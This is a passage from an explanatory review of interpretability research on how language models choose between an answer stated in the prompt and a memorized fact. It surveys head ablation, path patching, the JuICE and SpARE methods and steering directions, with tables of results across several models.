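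In 96 percent of cases, GPT-2 small ranked the answer in the prompt above the one it had memorized. The prompt makes copying easy because its second sentence repeats the first verbatim up to the company's name.

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position and layer to track the logits for Apple and Google. In the early layers, Apple's logit was highest at the word "iPhone", and Google's was highest at the word "Google". The information therefore started in two places and had to reach the last token to affect the answer. At the last token, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 in the final one. Google's lead appeared only after the fifth of the 12 layers.

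They then measured how much each sublayer added to Google's lead at the last token:

Δ = logit added to Google − logit added to Apple

Δ was close to zero in the first five layers. In later layers, attention sublayers usually had a larger effect than MLP sublayers. Most of these attention sublayers favoured Google, but the last had a Δ of about −0.8. In Pythia-6.9B, MLP sublayers also helped the memorized answer in the final layers.

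A few heads accounted for much of this. Two heads in layer 9 supplied 65 percent of that layer's push towards Google. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 together supplied about 70 percent of the total push towards Apple. When Ortu and colleagues removed the two Apple heads, the share of memorized answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent.

These two heads lowered Google's logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. They look like memory heads, which would read "iPhone" and recall Apple, but they attended mainly to "Google" and added less to Apple's logit than the average head in their layers. McDougall and colleagues had already found that the same two heads suppress copying in GPT-2 small.

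If the memory head in the invented example were replaced by a suppressing head that adds nothing to Warsaw and takes 2.5 from London, London's lead would still fall by 2.5. Measuring only the difference between the two logits therefore can't distinguish the two heads. But the totals would be 4.5 for London and 4.0 for Warsaw, instead of 7.5 and 7.0, so if Paris had a total of 5.0, it would beat both cities instead of losing to both. Without the false sentence, the memory head would still recall Warsaw, but the suppressing head would have no copied city to lower.

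Ortu and colleagues suggest that suppression may be easier for a network to learn. A suppressing head only has to find a word in the prompt and lower its logit, so it doesn't need any information about who developed the iPhone. It can produce the right answer only if other components have already made Apple the strongest alternative.

Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by five in these two heads. This made the heads suppress the false answer more strongly, so the model gave it less often, and the share of memorized answers rose from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 percent. A head's attention to a word in the prompt is therefore no evidence that the head makes that word a more likely answer.

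Ortu's group found it easier to strengthen memorized answers than Yu's group did. They suggest that their wider range of facts helped them find more specialised heads, or that the difference came from the prompts or their more precise intervention. Their prompts all had one simple structure. Later studies have repeated the experiment in other settings, testing how far the result extends.

Ortu and colleagues also found that models gave the memorized answer more often when the two candidate words were closer in meaning. For the most similar tenth of pairs, Pythia-6.9B did so almost 45 percent of the time. One possible reason is that similar words have similar readout directions, so a component that raises one word's score also tends to raise the other's, which narrows the gap between them.

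### Removing the heads on one side

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, also used questions about capitals to trace where the last token gets its information. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J only on countries whose capitals the models knew. By blocking attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt, they found that it collected information in two stages. It first collected the relation ("capital of") and then the country from the question. In the middle and late layers, it collected the candidate answers from the false sentence in the prompt.

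Both candidate answers came largely from the false sentence. When GPT-2 XL gave the memorized answer, blocking attention to the false city made that answer more likely, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. In the Poland prompt, the word "London" in the false sentence would therefore supply the answer London, and the word "Poland" would help supply Warsaw.

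A second experiment added a true sentence before the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the correct capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it mostly copied the city from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. This may help explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues reported when a passage supported a model's memory, since an answer that agrees with memory can still be copied from the prompt.

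Jin and colleagues looked for the responsible heads by estimating how sensitive the output was to each one. The top 5 percent for the memorized answer (memory heads) and the top 5 percent for the in-context answer (context heads) differed clearly in what they added at the last token. The top word was more often the memorized answer for memory heads and the in-context answer for context heads. GPT-2 XL therefore seems to have heads that promote the memorized answer directly, in contrast to the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small.

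Because this first estimate mixes the effects of different heads, they then used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect. To score a context head, they took three steps:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a prompt that replaces the false city with a marker for an unknown word, and record the heads again.
3. Run the normal prompt again with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

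The fixed outputs stop other heads from reacting to the change. The score is

S = average of (g in the normal run − g in the changed run)

where g measures how far the model's output favours the in-context answer over the memorized one. A positive score means that the head helps the in-context answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. To score memory heads, they replaced the country's name instead of the city and reversed the sign of g.

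The PH3 method (short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing") removes the most harmful heads by setting their output to zero. To get more in-context answers, it removes the heads with the most negative context scores, and to get more memorized answers, it removes those with the most negative memory scores. Removing about 5 percent of all heads usually worked well. The table shows the results on capitals and the effect of telling the model to ignore the text and answer from memory.

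| Model | Memorized answers, unchanged | Memorized, told to use memory | Memorized, after PH3 | In-context answers, unchanged | In-context, after PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 12.5% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 29.8% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5% | 19.7% | 95.0% | 59.5% | 97.0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2% | 17.7% | 93.4% | 59.8% | 97.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3% | 44.7% | 90.2% | 46.6% | 81.7% |
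| Pythia-12B | 59.7% | 5.8% | 95.0% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 46.3% | 36.0% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 60.6% | 0.4% | 86.3% | 39.4% | 92.1% |

The instruction to use memory had the opposite effect in all eight models, probably because most of them had not been trained to follow instructions. PH3 also increased memorized answers much more easily than scaling had for Yu and colleagues. But PH3 removed around 60 heads in a model like GPT-2 XL, whereas Yu and colleagues changed only one, and PH3 started from facts that the models were known to have learned.

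The normal role of the removed heads is less clear. Path patching changes only the city in the prompt to find heads that work against the in-context answer. A head that read only the country's name should have almost the same output in both runs and score near zero. The heads with strongly negative scores must therefore respond to the city in some way, which fits suppression at least as well as recall.

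Jin and colleagues chose all the heads using facts about capital cities and then tested them on other relations. They concluded that the heads were universal, but the results were uneven. In GPT-2 XL, PH3 raised memorized answers from 42.2 to 74.4 percent for official languages, but only from 37.2 to 50.9 percent for the countries where cities are located. In Llama2-13B, removing heads that worked against memorized answers cut in-context answers about continents from 93.3 to 45.4 percent, but raised memorized answers only from 5.6 to 11.9 percent. More than 40 percent of the replies then gave neither answer, so suppressing one answer doesn't ensure that the model gives the other.

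PH3 also helped with realistic questions for which a search system had retrieved five passages. On 1,000 such questions, removing heads raised recall (how much of the correct answer appears in the reply) by an average of 4.8 points across three models. Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 6.2 points, but that includes the effect of an instruction to rely on the text. They did not test how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

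### Newer models and a third role for heads

These three studies used models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters and presented almost every conflict in a single short sentence. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) used full passages and three newer models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. These models are still small compared with current frontier models.

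The atlas uses a method called AttnLRP, which starts from the logit of an answer and works backwards through the network, assigning each activation a share of the responsibility. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes effects that pass through later components. Kahardipraja and colleagues scored each head h by comparing two situations:

D(h) = average relevance of h to a false answer from a passage − average relevance of h to the correct answer without a passage

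The 100 heads with the highest scores are the context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the memory heads. The atlas calls them in-context heads and parametric heads, respectively. Each group makes up roughly 10 to 15 percent of a model's heads.

The atlas counts only contributions that raise the answer's score (positive relevance). It leaves out negative contributions, such as those of the two heads in GPT-2 small that lowered the copied word's score. It also identifies memory heads using questions without a passage, where nothing competes with recall. It therefore shows which heads support each source but can't show how the heads oppose each other within one prompt.

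Ablation confirmed that these heads affect the model's answers. In Llama, removing the top 20 context heads on questions with a passage, or the top 20 memory heads on questions without one, lowered recall by 14 to 64 percent depending on the dataset and setting. Removing all 100 of these heads lowered it by 44 to 69 percent, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing the heads also hurt performance on TriviaQA, a set of questions that wasn't used to identify them.

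Removing memory heads hardly affected answers based on a passage, and slightly improved them when the passage was false, as the additive account would predict. But removing context heads also harmed answers from memory, when there was no passage to copy from. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing context heads into retrieval heads, which draw on the answer in the passage, and task heads, which draw on the question. The model needs the question for both copying and recall. Task heads matter most in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones.

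They tested all three roles with a set of short biographies of 4,255 people:

- For task heads, they recorded the heads' output on a question such as what someone's occupation was. They added it at the end of another person's biography, which had no question, and checked whether the model answered the missing question.
- For memory heads, they took the output from a statement about one person, added it to a question about an unrelated person, and checked whether the reply described the first.
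- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a famous poem in a biography, raised the heads' attention to it and checked whether the model copied it.

The table gives recall in percent, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Heads | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task heads | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Memory heads | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
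| Retrieval heads | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The lower scores for memory heads fit the earlier evidence that recall needs more than attention. A head may pass on some information about a person without supplying everything the answer needs.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads in 12 models with task heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and found that learning from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on the task heads. This complicates the older idea that induction heads explain most of what models do with a prompt. Copying remains important for in-context answers, but the model also needs to work out what the question asks for.

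Kahardipraja and colleagues used the retrieval heads to tell where an answer came from. They trained a simple probe on how strongly each of these heads promoted the answer's first token. In every model, the probe scored an answer taken from the passage higher than one from memory in at least 94 percent of pairs. For answers from a passage, the heads' attention also located the source word in 84 to 97 percent of cases. The probe detects that the model is copying but doesn't show why it copied instead of recalling.

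## Do attention heads keep the same roles on other prompts and models?

If a network has dedicated context heads and memory heads, a head that favours Warsaw over London should also favour Apple over Google, however the prompt is worded. The first experiments left this largely open. In 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published three attempts to reproduce the results of Ortu and colleagues, who had found two heads in GPT-2 small that work against copying. Maria Heuss co-authored all three, so they are not fully independent.

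### What the reproductions confirmed

The core findings held up in GPT-2 small. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) and *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025) both found that the competition appears mainly in the later layers and that a small set of attention heads drives it. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the key intervention, multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word, and again got far more memorized answers. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. The main results also held in Pythia-6.9B, which Wiegman's group did not test.

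One of the two flaws in the original prompts was that they included facts the models couldn't complete without the false sentence, which Ortu and colleagues had meant to exclude. Dotsinski and colleagues found that Pythia could complete 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts this way, but GPT-2 small only 5,179. After they rebuilt the dataset with stricter filtering, multiplying the attention by five still raised the share of memorized answers from 5 to 46 percent, so this flaw doesn't explain the effect.

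The other, more serious flaw is that many prompts ask which company makes a product whose name begins with the company's name, such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007. A model can copy the correct answer from the name without using its memory. Campregher and colleagues found the correct answer inside the subject's name in 62 percent of GPT-2's prompts and 29 percent of Pythia's. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer on 71 percent of these prompts, but on only 23 percent of the others.

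Some of that gap may come from facts GPT-2 never learned, since Campregher's group used the original prompts. But Pythia had learned most of the facts it was tested on, and the same kind of change raised its correct answers only from about 30 to 40 percent on prompts without the hint. Much of the apparent shift towards memory in GPT-2 may therefore have been a shift from copying one word of the prompt to copying another.

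### Other wordings, subjects and models

Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the memorized answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the original form. Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the two heads. With both changes, the false answer fell to 175 of 4,329 replies, or 4 percent, but the correct answer rose only to 2,751, or 64 percent. The remaining replies gave neither, as we would expect if the heads make the copied word less likely without recalling the right one.

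Campregher and colleagues also varied the sentence structure. When the false claim read "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the second sentence kept its usual form, GPT-2 gave the memorized answer 22 percent of the time, and up to 77 percent after the intervention. When both sentences used the "Consider" pattern, it gave the memorized answer less than 1 percent of the time before the intervention and up to 45 percent after. The heads' effect had the same direction in both cases, but copying was harder to overcome when the two sentences had the same structure.

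In GPT-2 small, strengthening the two heads made correct answers outnumber false ones only in the vehicle, computer and telecommunications categories. Dotsinski and colleagues point out that the vehicle and computer categories made up more than half of the dataset and consisted almost entirely of the product names that give the answer away. Strengthening the heads also had less effect on prompts from MQuAKE, another collection of facts, but only 228 of those prompts passed the filters.

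Campregher and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, head 10 in layer 18 and head 5 in layer 24 each favoured the in-context answer in some categories and the memorized answer in others. Head 5 in layer 24 favoured the prompt for locations and memory for languages. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. In GPT-2 small, the strongest heads varied in strength across categories, but each kept favouring the same type of answer. Heads might specialise more in larger models, but these two models also differ in architecture and training data.

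Dotsinski and colleagues found that attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. One head clearly favoured the in-context answer, and several weakly favoured the memorized one. Switching off the context head, or multiplying the attention of the two strongest memory heads by five, raised the share of memorized answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Either many heads in this model contribute to the choice, or the logit lens fails to identify the important ones. The atlas by Kahardipraja and colleagues fits the first explanation, since its large effects in the instruction-tuned version of this model came from removing 20 to 100 heads at once.

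### Do the heads suppress all copying or only false copying?

The two heads in GPT-2 small might suppress any copied word, or only copied words that contradict the model's memory.

Campregher and colleagues tested this by making the first sentence true: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should have had little effect if they suppressed only false words, but multiplying their attention by five cut GPT-2's correct answers to below 90 percent, and by ten to below 70 percent. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent at ten, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The researchers concluded that the heads suppress copying in general.

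Wiegman and colleagues instead describe the same heads in GPT-2 as copy regulators, which weaken the copying of false information and strengthen the copying of true information. The milder drop on true sentences is not clear evidence for this, because it would also occur if the heads treated true and false sentences alike. When the sentence is true, recall still supports Apple after the heads have weakened the copy.

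The heads do not retrieve the fact themselves under either account, and Campregher's results better support general suppression. But multiplying attention by ten may not show what a head contributes at its normal strength, so the disagreement is not fully settled.

### Heads that switch sides when the false claim gets longer

Li and colleagues asked whether heads keep their roles when only the strength of the conflict changes. Their dataset, ParaConflict, covers the same six relations as the 2026 experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, with about 200 to 500 facts each. Every fact comes in three versions:

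- **No conflict.** "The name of the capital city of France is"
- **A false sentence.** The prompt first states that the capital is Beijing and then repeats the unfinished sentence.
- **A false paragraph.** Several fluent sentences describe Beijing as the heart of France, followed by a question and the start of an answer.

In one experiment, researchers removed one component of Gemma-2b at a time and measured how the probability of the correct, memorized capital changed. When the prompt didn't conflict with the model's memory, removing almost any component lowered that probability. When the prompt included a false sentence, some removals raised it and others lowered it. When the prompt included a false paragraph, almost every removal raised it. Only 6 of the 26 attention sublayers and 1 of the 26 MLP sublayers raised the probability in all three versions when removed.

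They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the in-context answer after a false sentence. By that measure, these heads promote the memorized answer. The table shows how removing each one changed the average probability of the two answers.

| Head removed | False sentence: in-context | False sentence: memorized | False paragraph: in-context | False paragraph: memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
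| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The last two heads counted against the in-context answer after a false sentence but in favor of it after a false paragraph, although both texts contained the same claim. The texts differ in length and format, so it isn't clear which difference caused the change.

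The effect of removing several heads together also differed from the sum of their separate effects. In the paragraph version, the unmodified model gave the correct capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had helped. Wiegman and colleagues saw the opposite in GPT-2, where strengthening several heads together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. In both cases, changing one head alters the input to later ones, so a head's effect depends on what else has changed.

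### One head with two functions

Li and colleagues explain these results by what they call the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that one head can contribute to both answers. They show how this could work in a two-layer network with one head per layer, which has to learn both copying and recall.

The first head marks each word with the word before it, as in the induction circuit. The second head attends to two kinds of position, the word that followed an earlier "is" and the name of the subject. It copies the former and converts the latter into the memorized answer. Because softmax turns attention scores into weights by exponentiating them, the memorized answer wins if

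e^r · m > e^c · k

where r and c are the head's attention scores for the subject and for the word to be copied, and m and k are how strongly the head then promotes the memorized and the copied answer. Take invented values of r = 2, m = 3, c = 3 and k = 1. Recall gets 22.2 and copying gets 20.1, so the network recalls. If c rises to 3.2, copying gets 24.5 and the network copies. The same head produces both results.

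This network also shows why removing heads can backfire. When copying dominates, removing either head weakens the copied answer, so both look like context heads. But without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy and becomes a pure memory head. Removing both therefore destroys the recall that removing only the first would have revealed.

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a second head, but their proof relies on strong simplifications, including a first layer that has already learned its task. The proof makes superposition plausible in large models but doesn't show that the heads in Gemma work this way. Alternatively, a head could add the same information in both versions while later components respond to it differently. The removal experiment doesn't rule this out, because it measures a head's total effect, including what later components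 do with its output.

### Running the model twice

The method that Li and colleagues built on this idea is called Just Run Twice, or JuICE. It has two stages:

1. **Choose the heads.** Strengthen or weaken each head on four examples, in all three versions, and measure the change in the probability of the desired answer. Drop any head that hurts in one of the versions, then keep the 5 or 10 best for strengthening and the same number for weakening.
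2. **Run the model twice.** Store the chosen heads' outputs in a normal first run. In the second run, add a multiple of each stored output to the same head, with a positive factor to strengthen it and a negative one to weaken it.

The stored outputs come from an unmodified run, so the correction doesn't depend on how changing one head affects the others. In the small network, the correction subtracts what the second head copied in the first run and keeps what that head recalls in the second run.

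The table shows average accuracy over the six relations when the aim was to recover the true answer. It compares JuICE with a version that makes its changes in a single run and with PH3, Jin and colleagues' removal method.

| Model | No conflict, unchanged | False paragraph, unchanged | PH3 | Single run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1% | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
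| Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 77.0% | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 62.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| StableLM2-1.6b | 59.8% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

With JuICE, the Llama models were at least as accurate after a false paragraph as they were without any conflict. The second run added 3 to 21 points, so much of the improvement came from choosing heads that behaved consistently. With a single false sentence, PH3 was nearly as good as JuICE in Llama2-7B and slightly better in OLMo-7B. JuICE's advantage is therefore clearest when the conflict differs from the kind Jin and colleagues designed PH3 for.

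JuICE can also make models follow the prompt, but the evidence is less consistent. It raised Llama3-8B's average accuracy on five tests from 43.4 to 66.8 percent. By far the largest gain, from 24.5 to 75.4 percent, was on completing proverbs with an unusual ending, the test Li and colleagues had used to choose the heads. On question answering with swapped names, accuracy rose from 18.5 to 35.3 percent. Contrastive decoding, an existing method that amplifies the passage's effect on the output without changing any heads, did about as well.

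### Conflicts between two memories

A model can also hold two memorized answers to the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* created such cases by further training four models on short biographies of invented people. 1,000 of these people had two biographies that named different universities or employers. The researchers also trained a copy of each model on data without the contradictions.

In GPT-2 XL, both copies grew more certain of their next word at the same pace through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the clean copy kept growing more certain while the other grew less certain. The remaining models showed the same late divergence. This suggests that late competition is not limited to conflicts with the prompt, since these prompts contained no false sentence to copy.

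The researchers then copied activations from the clean model into the conflicted one to see whether its answer changed. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the output of the best single attention layer changed 59 percent of answers about invented people. Replacing 30 heads, chosen from any layer and separately for each question, changed 92 percent. On contradictory statements about real people and events, the same two interventions changed 27 and 35 percent of answers.

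To look for heads that resolve conflicts in general, the researchers selected those among the strongest contributors in at least half of the cases. Qwen3-4B had 24 such heads, and replacing them changed only 52 percent of answers about invented people and 14 percent of the real-world ones. GPT-2 XL had only five, and replacing them changed less than 5 percent of answers. The search was coarse and did not cover MLP sublayers, so it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, but it doesn't support the idea that a few heads resolve every conflict. JuICE, which the researchers also applied case by case, worked much better.

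Many heads supported both answers, as superposition would predict. For each answer, the researchers took the 30 strongest heads and dropped those that contributed strongly to both. This left an average of only 7 to 14 heads for invented people and 5 to 11 for real-world facts. The overlap may also have a simpler explanation. Two universities are answers of the same type, so relation heads like those Chughtai and colleagues described would support both.

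### Names and pictures

Changing how the prompt presents the subject can alter the competition well before the last token. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven models that process text and images a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. They then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false statement.

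Most models gave the memorized answer more often for pictures than for names. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized answer 2 percent of the time for names and 83 percent for pictures. When asked for the artist of a work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it 4 percent of the time for names and 52 percent for pictures. The gap varied widely between questions, and it was small or reversed in Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain this exception, because larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed a gap.

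To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues studied one model from each of the three families on the questions with the largest gaps. They measured each model's preference as

M = log P(memorized answer) − log P(in-context answer)

and removed the outputs of five consecutive MLP sublayers at the position of the name or picture, where recall normally starts. For pictures, removing the early or middle ones shifted M strongly towards the in-context answer. For names, it made much less difference, as if the sublayers were already contributing little.

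They then stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For names, M rose sharply towards the memorized answer. To check whether this happened simply because the false answer no longer reached the subject's position, they repeated the test with the MLP outputs held at their values from the normal run. Most of the rise disappeared, so attention to the false statement works largely by reducing what the MLP sublayers recall. For pictures, blocking this attention had only a small effect.

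The researchers suggest that a model needs more layers to recognise a picture than a name, so the conflict emerges too late to suppress recall. They tested this by copying the picture's vectors from a late layer into the first one, so that the model started with an already processed picture. Memorised answers then fell to nearly the rate for names. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap.

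This suppression helps the in-context answer because it weakens recall, whereas the suppression in GPT-2 small weakens copying and so has the opposite effect. It also qualifies Google DeepMind's earlier finding that the lookup of an athlete's sport hardly depends on context, which came from prompts that did not contradict the facts the model was looking up.

### Location, attention and individual heads

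The finding that the winning answer appears late has held up best. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit came from the last layer alone. But this evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows when an answer becomes readable. Part of the decision may already have happened by then, since Paraselli's group changed the outcome by intervening in early and middle layers.

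Attention has also remained important on other prompts and models, although the architecture partly guarantees this. The finding that attention can weaken either copying or recall is more informative. The experiments with pictures and names show that it does so partly through the MLP sublayers, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that attention alone settles the conflict between them.

The roles of individual heads have held up least, though some carry over to other prompts. GPT-2's two suppressing heads kept pushing in the same direction when Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, from "Repeat" to "Pretend the following is true". The heads that Li and colleagues chose using capitals alone also worked for sports, authors and companies. But Li and colleagues had first discarded every head that failed in any of the three versions, including heads that looked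 just as influential on a single kind of prompt. "Context head" and "memory head" are therefore best read as descriptions of what a head does in one model on the prompts tested.

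## Can a single direction set how much a model relies on the prompt?

Even if individual heads favor the prompt's answer in some cases and the memorized answer in others, they may all respond to a common signal. Suppose the residual stream contained one number that was high when the model was about to rely on the prompt and low when it was about to rely on memory. Later components could then copy London or recall Warsaw depending on this number, and changing it would change the answer.

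Such a number is the dot product u·h, where h is the residual stream at one position and u is a vector of length one that gives the direction. Researchers can overwrite the component of h along u and leave the rest of h alone, or add a multiple of u. Several groups have used these methods to shift whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory, but they looked for the direction in different places.

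### A direction learned from instructions

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, started with prompts that specify which source the model should use. Each pair of prompts had the same false passage and the same question, but one included an instruction to ignore the passage and the other an instruction to use only the passage. A pair counted as correct only if the model gave its memorized answer to the first prompt and the passage's answer to the second, so a model that always copies from the passage scores zero.

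They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task and then searched for the direction in three steps:

1. **Find the layers.** They copied attention outputs at the last token from one prompt of a pair into the run on the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 (of 32) was enough to flip the answer either way. The in-context answer still had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the instruction, while later ones fetch the answer.
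2. **Learn the direction.** At layer 16, they replaced only the component along u, using its value from the other run:

   h′ = h + (u·h_other − u·h)u

The researchers kept the model fixed and trained the direction u so that this swap flipped the answer as reliably as possible. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the component along u to 6 for the in-context answer or −6 for the memorized one.

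With the value set by hand, the trained model got 83 percent of pairs right, compared with 95 percent when given written instructions. The direction also worked in the ordinary instruct model, which was never trained on the task. That model got 73 percent right, far more than it did with written instructions.

The base model scored 0 percent when it saw only the passage and the question. But with ten worked examples in the prompt, it did better with the direction than with instructions. The direction had little effect in a base model that Minder and colleagues trained on the task. They suspect this model's weights differed most from those of the model in which they learned the direction.

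The same search found a working direction in Gemma-2-9B and another in Mistral-7B. The useful values were 5 and −5 in Mistral but −100 and 150 in Gemma, so they can't be compared across model families.

Minder and colleagues also measured the component when the prompt contained an instruction. Versions of Llama in which its value differed more between the two instructions obeyed them better, with a correlation of 0.908. Steering worked best when the model could copy the answer directly from the prompt. If the prompt says that 5 + 1 = 8 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, a model following the prompt must also divide 8 by 2, and the models did this less reliably.

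### Features that predict the choice

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) did not tell the model whether to answer from the prompt or from memory. They compared its activations before each kind of answer. Their method, SpARE, describes those activations with sparse autoencoder features.

SpARE selects features by their mutual information with the source of the answer:

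I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z)P(y))]

Here z is a feature's activation and y is the answer's source, either the prompt or memory. The result is zero if the activation doesn't help predict the source, and grows as the prediction improves. In each layer, SpARE keeps the highest-ranked features that together supply a set share of the total (1 percent in Gemma2-9B and 6 or 7 percent in the Llama models). A selected feature counts as a context feature if it was more active on average before answers from the prompt than before answers from memory, and otherwise as a memory feature.

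To steer a model towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features at the last token. It subtracts a context feature's current activation, up to that feature's average just before the model answers from the prompt. It raises a memory feature to its average just before the model answers from memory, unless the feature is already higher. In a made-up example, a context feature at 2 with an average of 3 loses 2, and a memory feature at 1 with an average of 4 gains 3. SpARE then multiplies every change by a chosen strength, about 2 in the Llama models. To steer towards the prompt, it swaps the roles of the two groups.

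The table gives the percentage of answers that came from the desired source when names in the passage were swapped, a kind of conflict that Longpre and colleagues introduced. Contrastive decoding changes the output probabilities instead of the activations, and the examples in the prompt show which source to use.

| Model and desired answer | Unchanged | Best other activation edit | Best contrastive decoding | Examples in the prompt | SpARE |
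|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, memorized | 26.6 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama2-7B, memorized | 22.2 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, memorized | 26.3 | 29.9 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama3-8B, in-context | 42.7 | 57.1 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama2-7B, in-context | 41.7 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, in-context | 46.0 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

Zhao and colleagues report that SpARE beat other activation edits by about 10 points and contrastive decoding by about 15. Its advantage over examples in the prompt was smaller, at only 1 point for memorized answers in Gemma. On a second dataset, SpARE raised memorized answers by 12 to 18 points and in-context answers by 23 to 29.

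Both halves of the edit were necessary. Adding the desired features without removing the others worked worse than no steering. When the undesired features were removed and none were added, the model gave neither the prompt's answer nor the memorized one (0 percent for each). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that SpARE removes the original behaviour effectively. But if the context features only encoded a preference for the prompt, removing them should have made the model give the memorized answer. Either these features also help the model produce an answer at all, or subtracting about twice their activation damages the residual stream.

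### Pushing at the false answer itself

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) obtained its direction from pairs of sentences that contain the same false answer. Elkhorn Ridge, for example, is in Antarctica. One sentence in its pair says the ridge is in the Americas, and the other says the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds. Only the first is relevant to the question of where the ridge is. The dataset has 7,642 items from 27 relations, such as birthplace, employer and continent.

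The arbitration vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence:

v = average for irrelevant sentences − average for relevant sentences

Farahani and colleagues calculated it separately for each layer and for three positions: the subject, the false answer and the last token. They then added αv to the residual stream. A positive α makes the activation more like that of an irrelevant sentence, and a negative α does the opposite. They tested two regimes:

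- **Suppressing copying.** The prompt states the false claim outright, so the unsteered model copies it almost every time. Adding the vector at the false answer with α = 30, in layers 2 to 6 depending on the model and dataset, brings back the memorized answer.
- **Reactivating copying.** The prompt mentions the false answer only in passing, as in "Official logs include the Americas entry", and the model tends to answer from memory. With α = −3, in layers 5 to 12 depending on the model, it copies the false answer instead.

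The table gives the highest success rate at any layer on PopQA, in percent. Unlike the other two models, T5Gemma has a separate encoder that processes the prompt.

| Model | Recall restored, question first | Recall restored, context first | Copying induced, question first | Copying induced, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 | 70 | 46 | 21 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25 | 52 | 15 | 8 |

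The numbers in the copying columns are less certain than the others. The paper's captions list them as the peaks after steering, but its main text gives nearly the same numbers for how often the unsteered models answered from memory.

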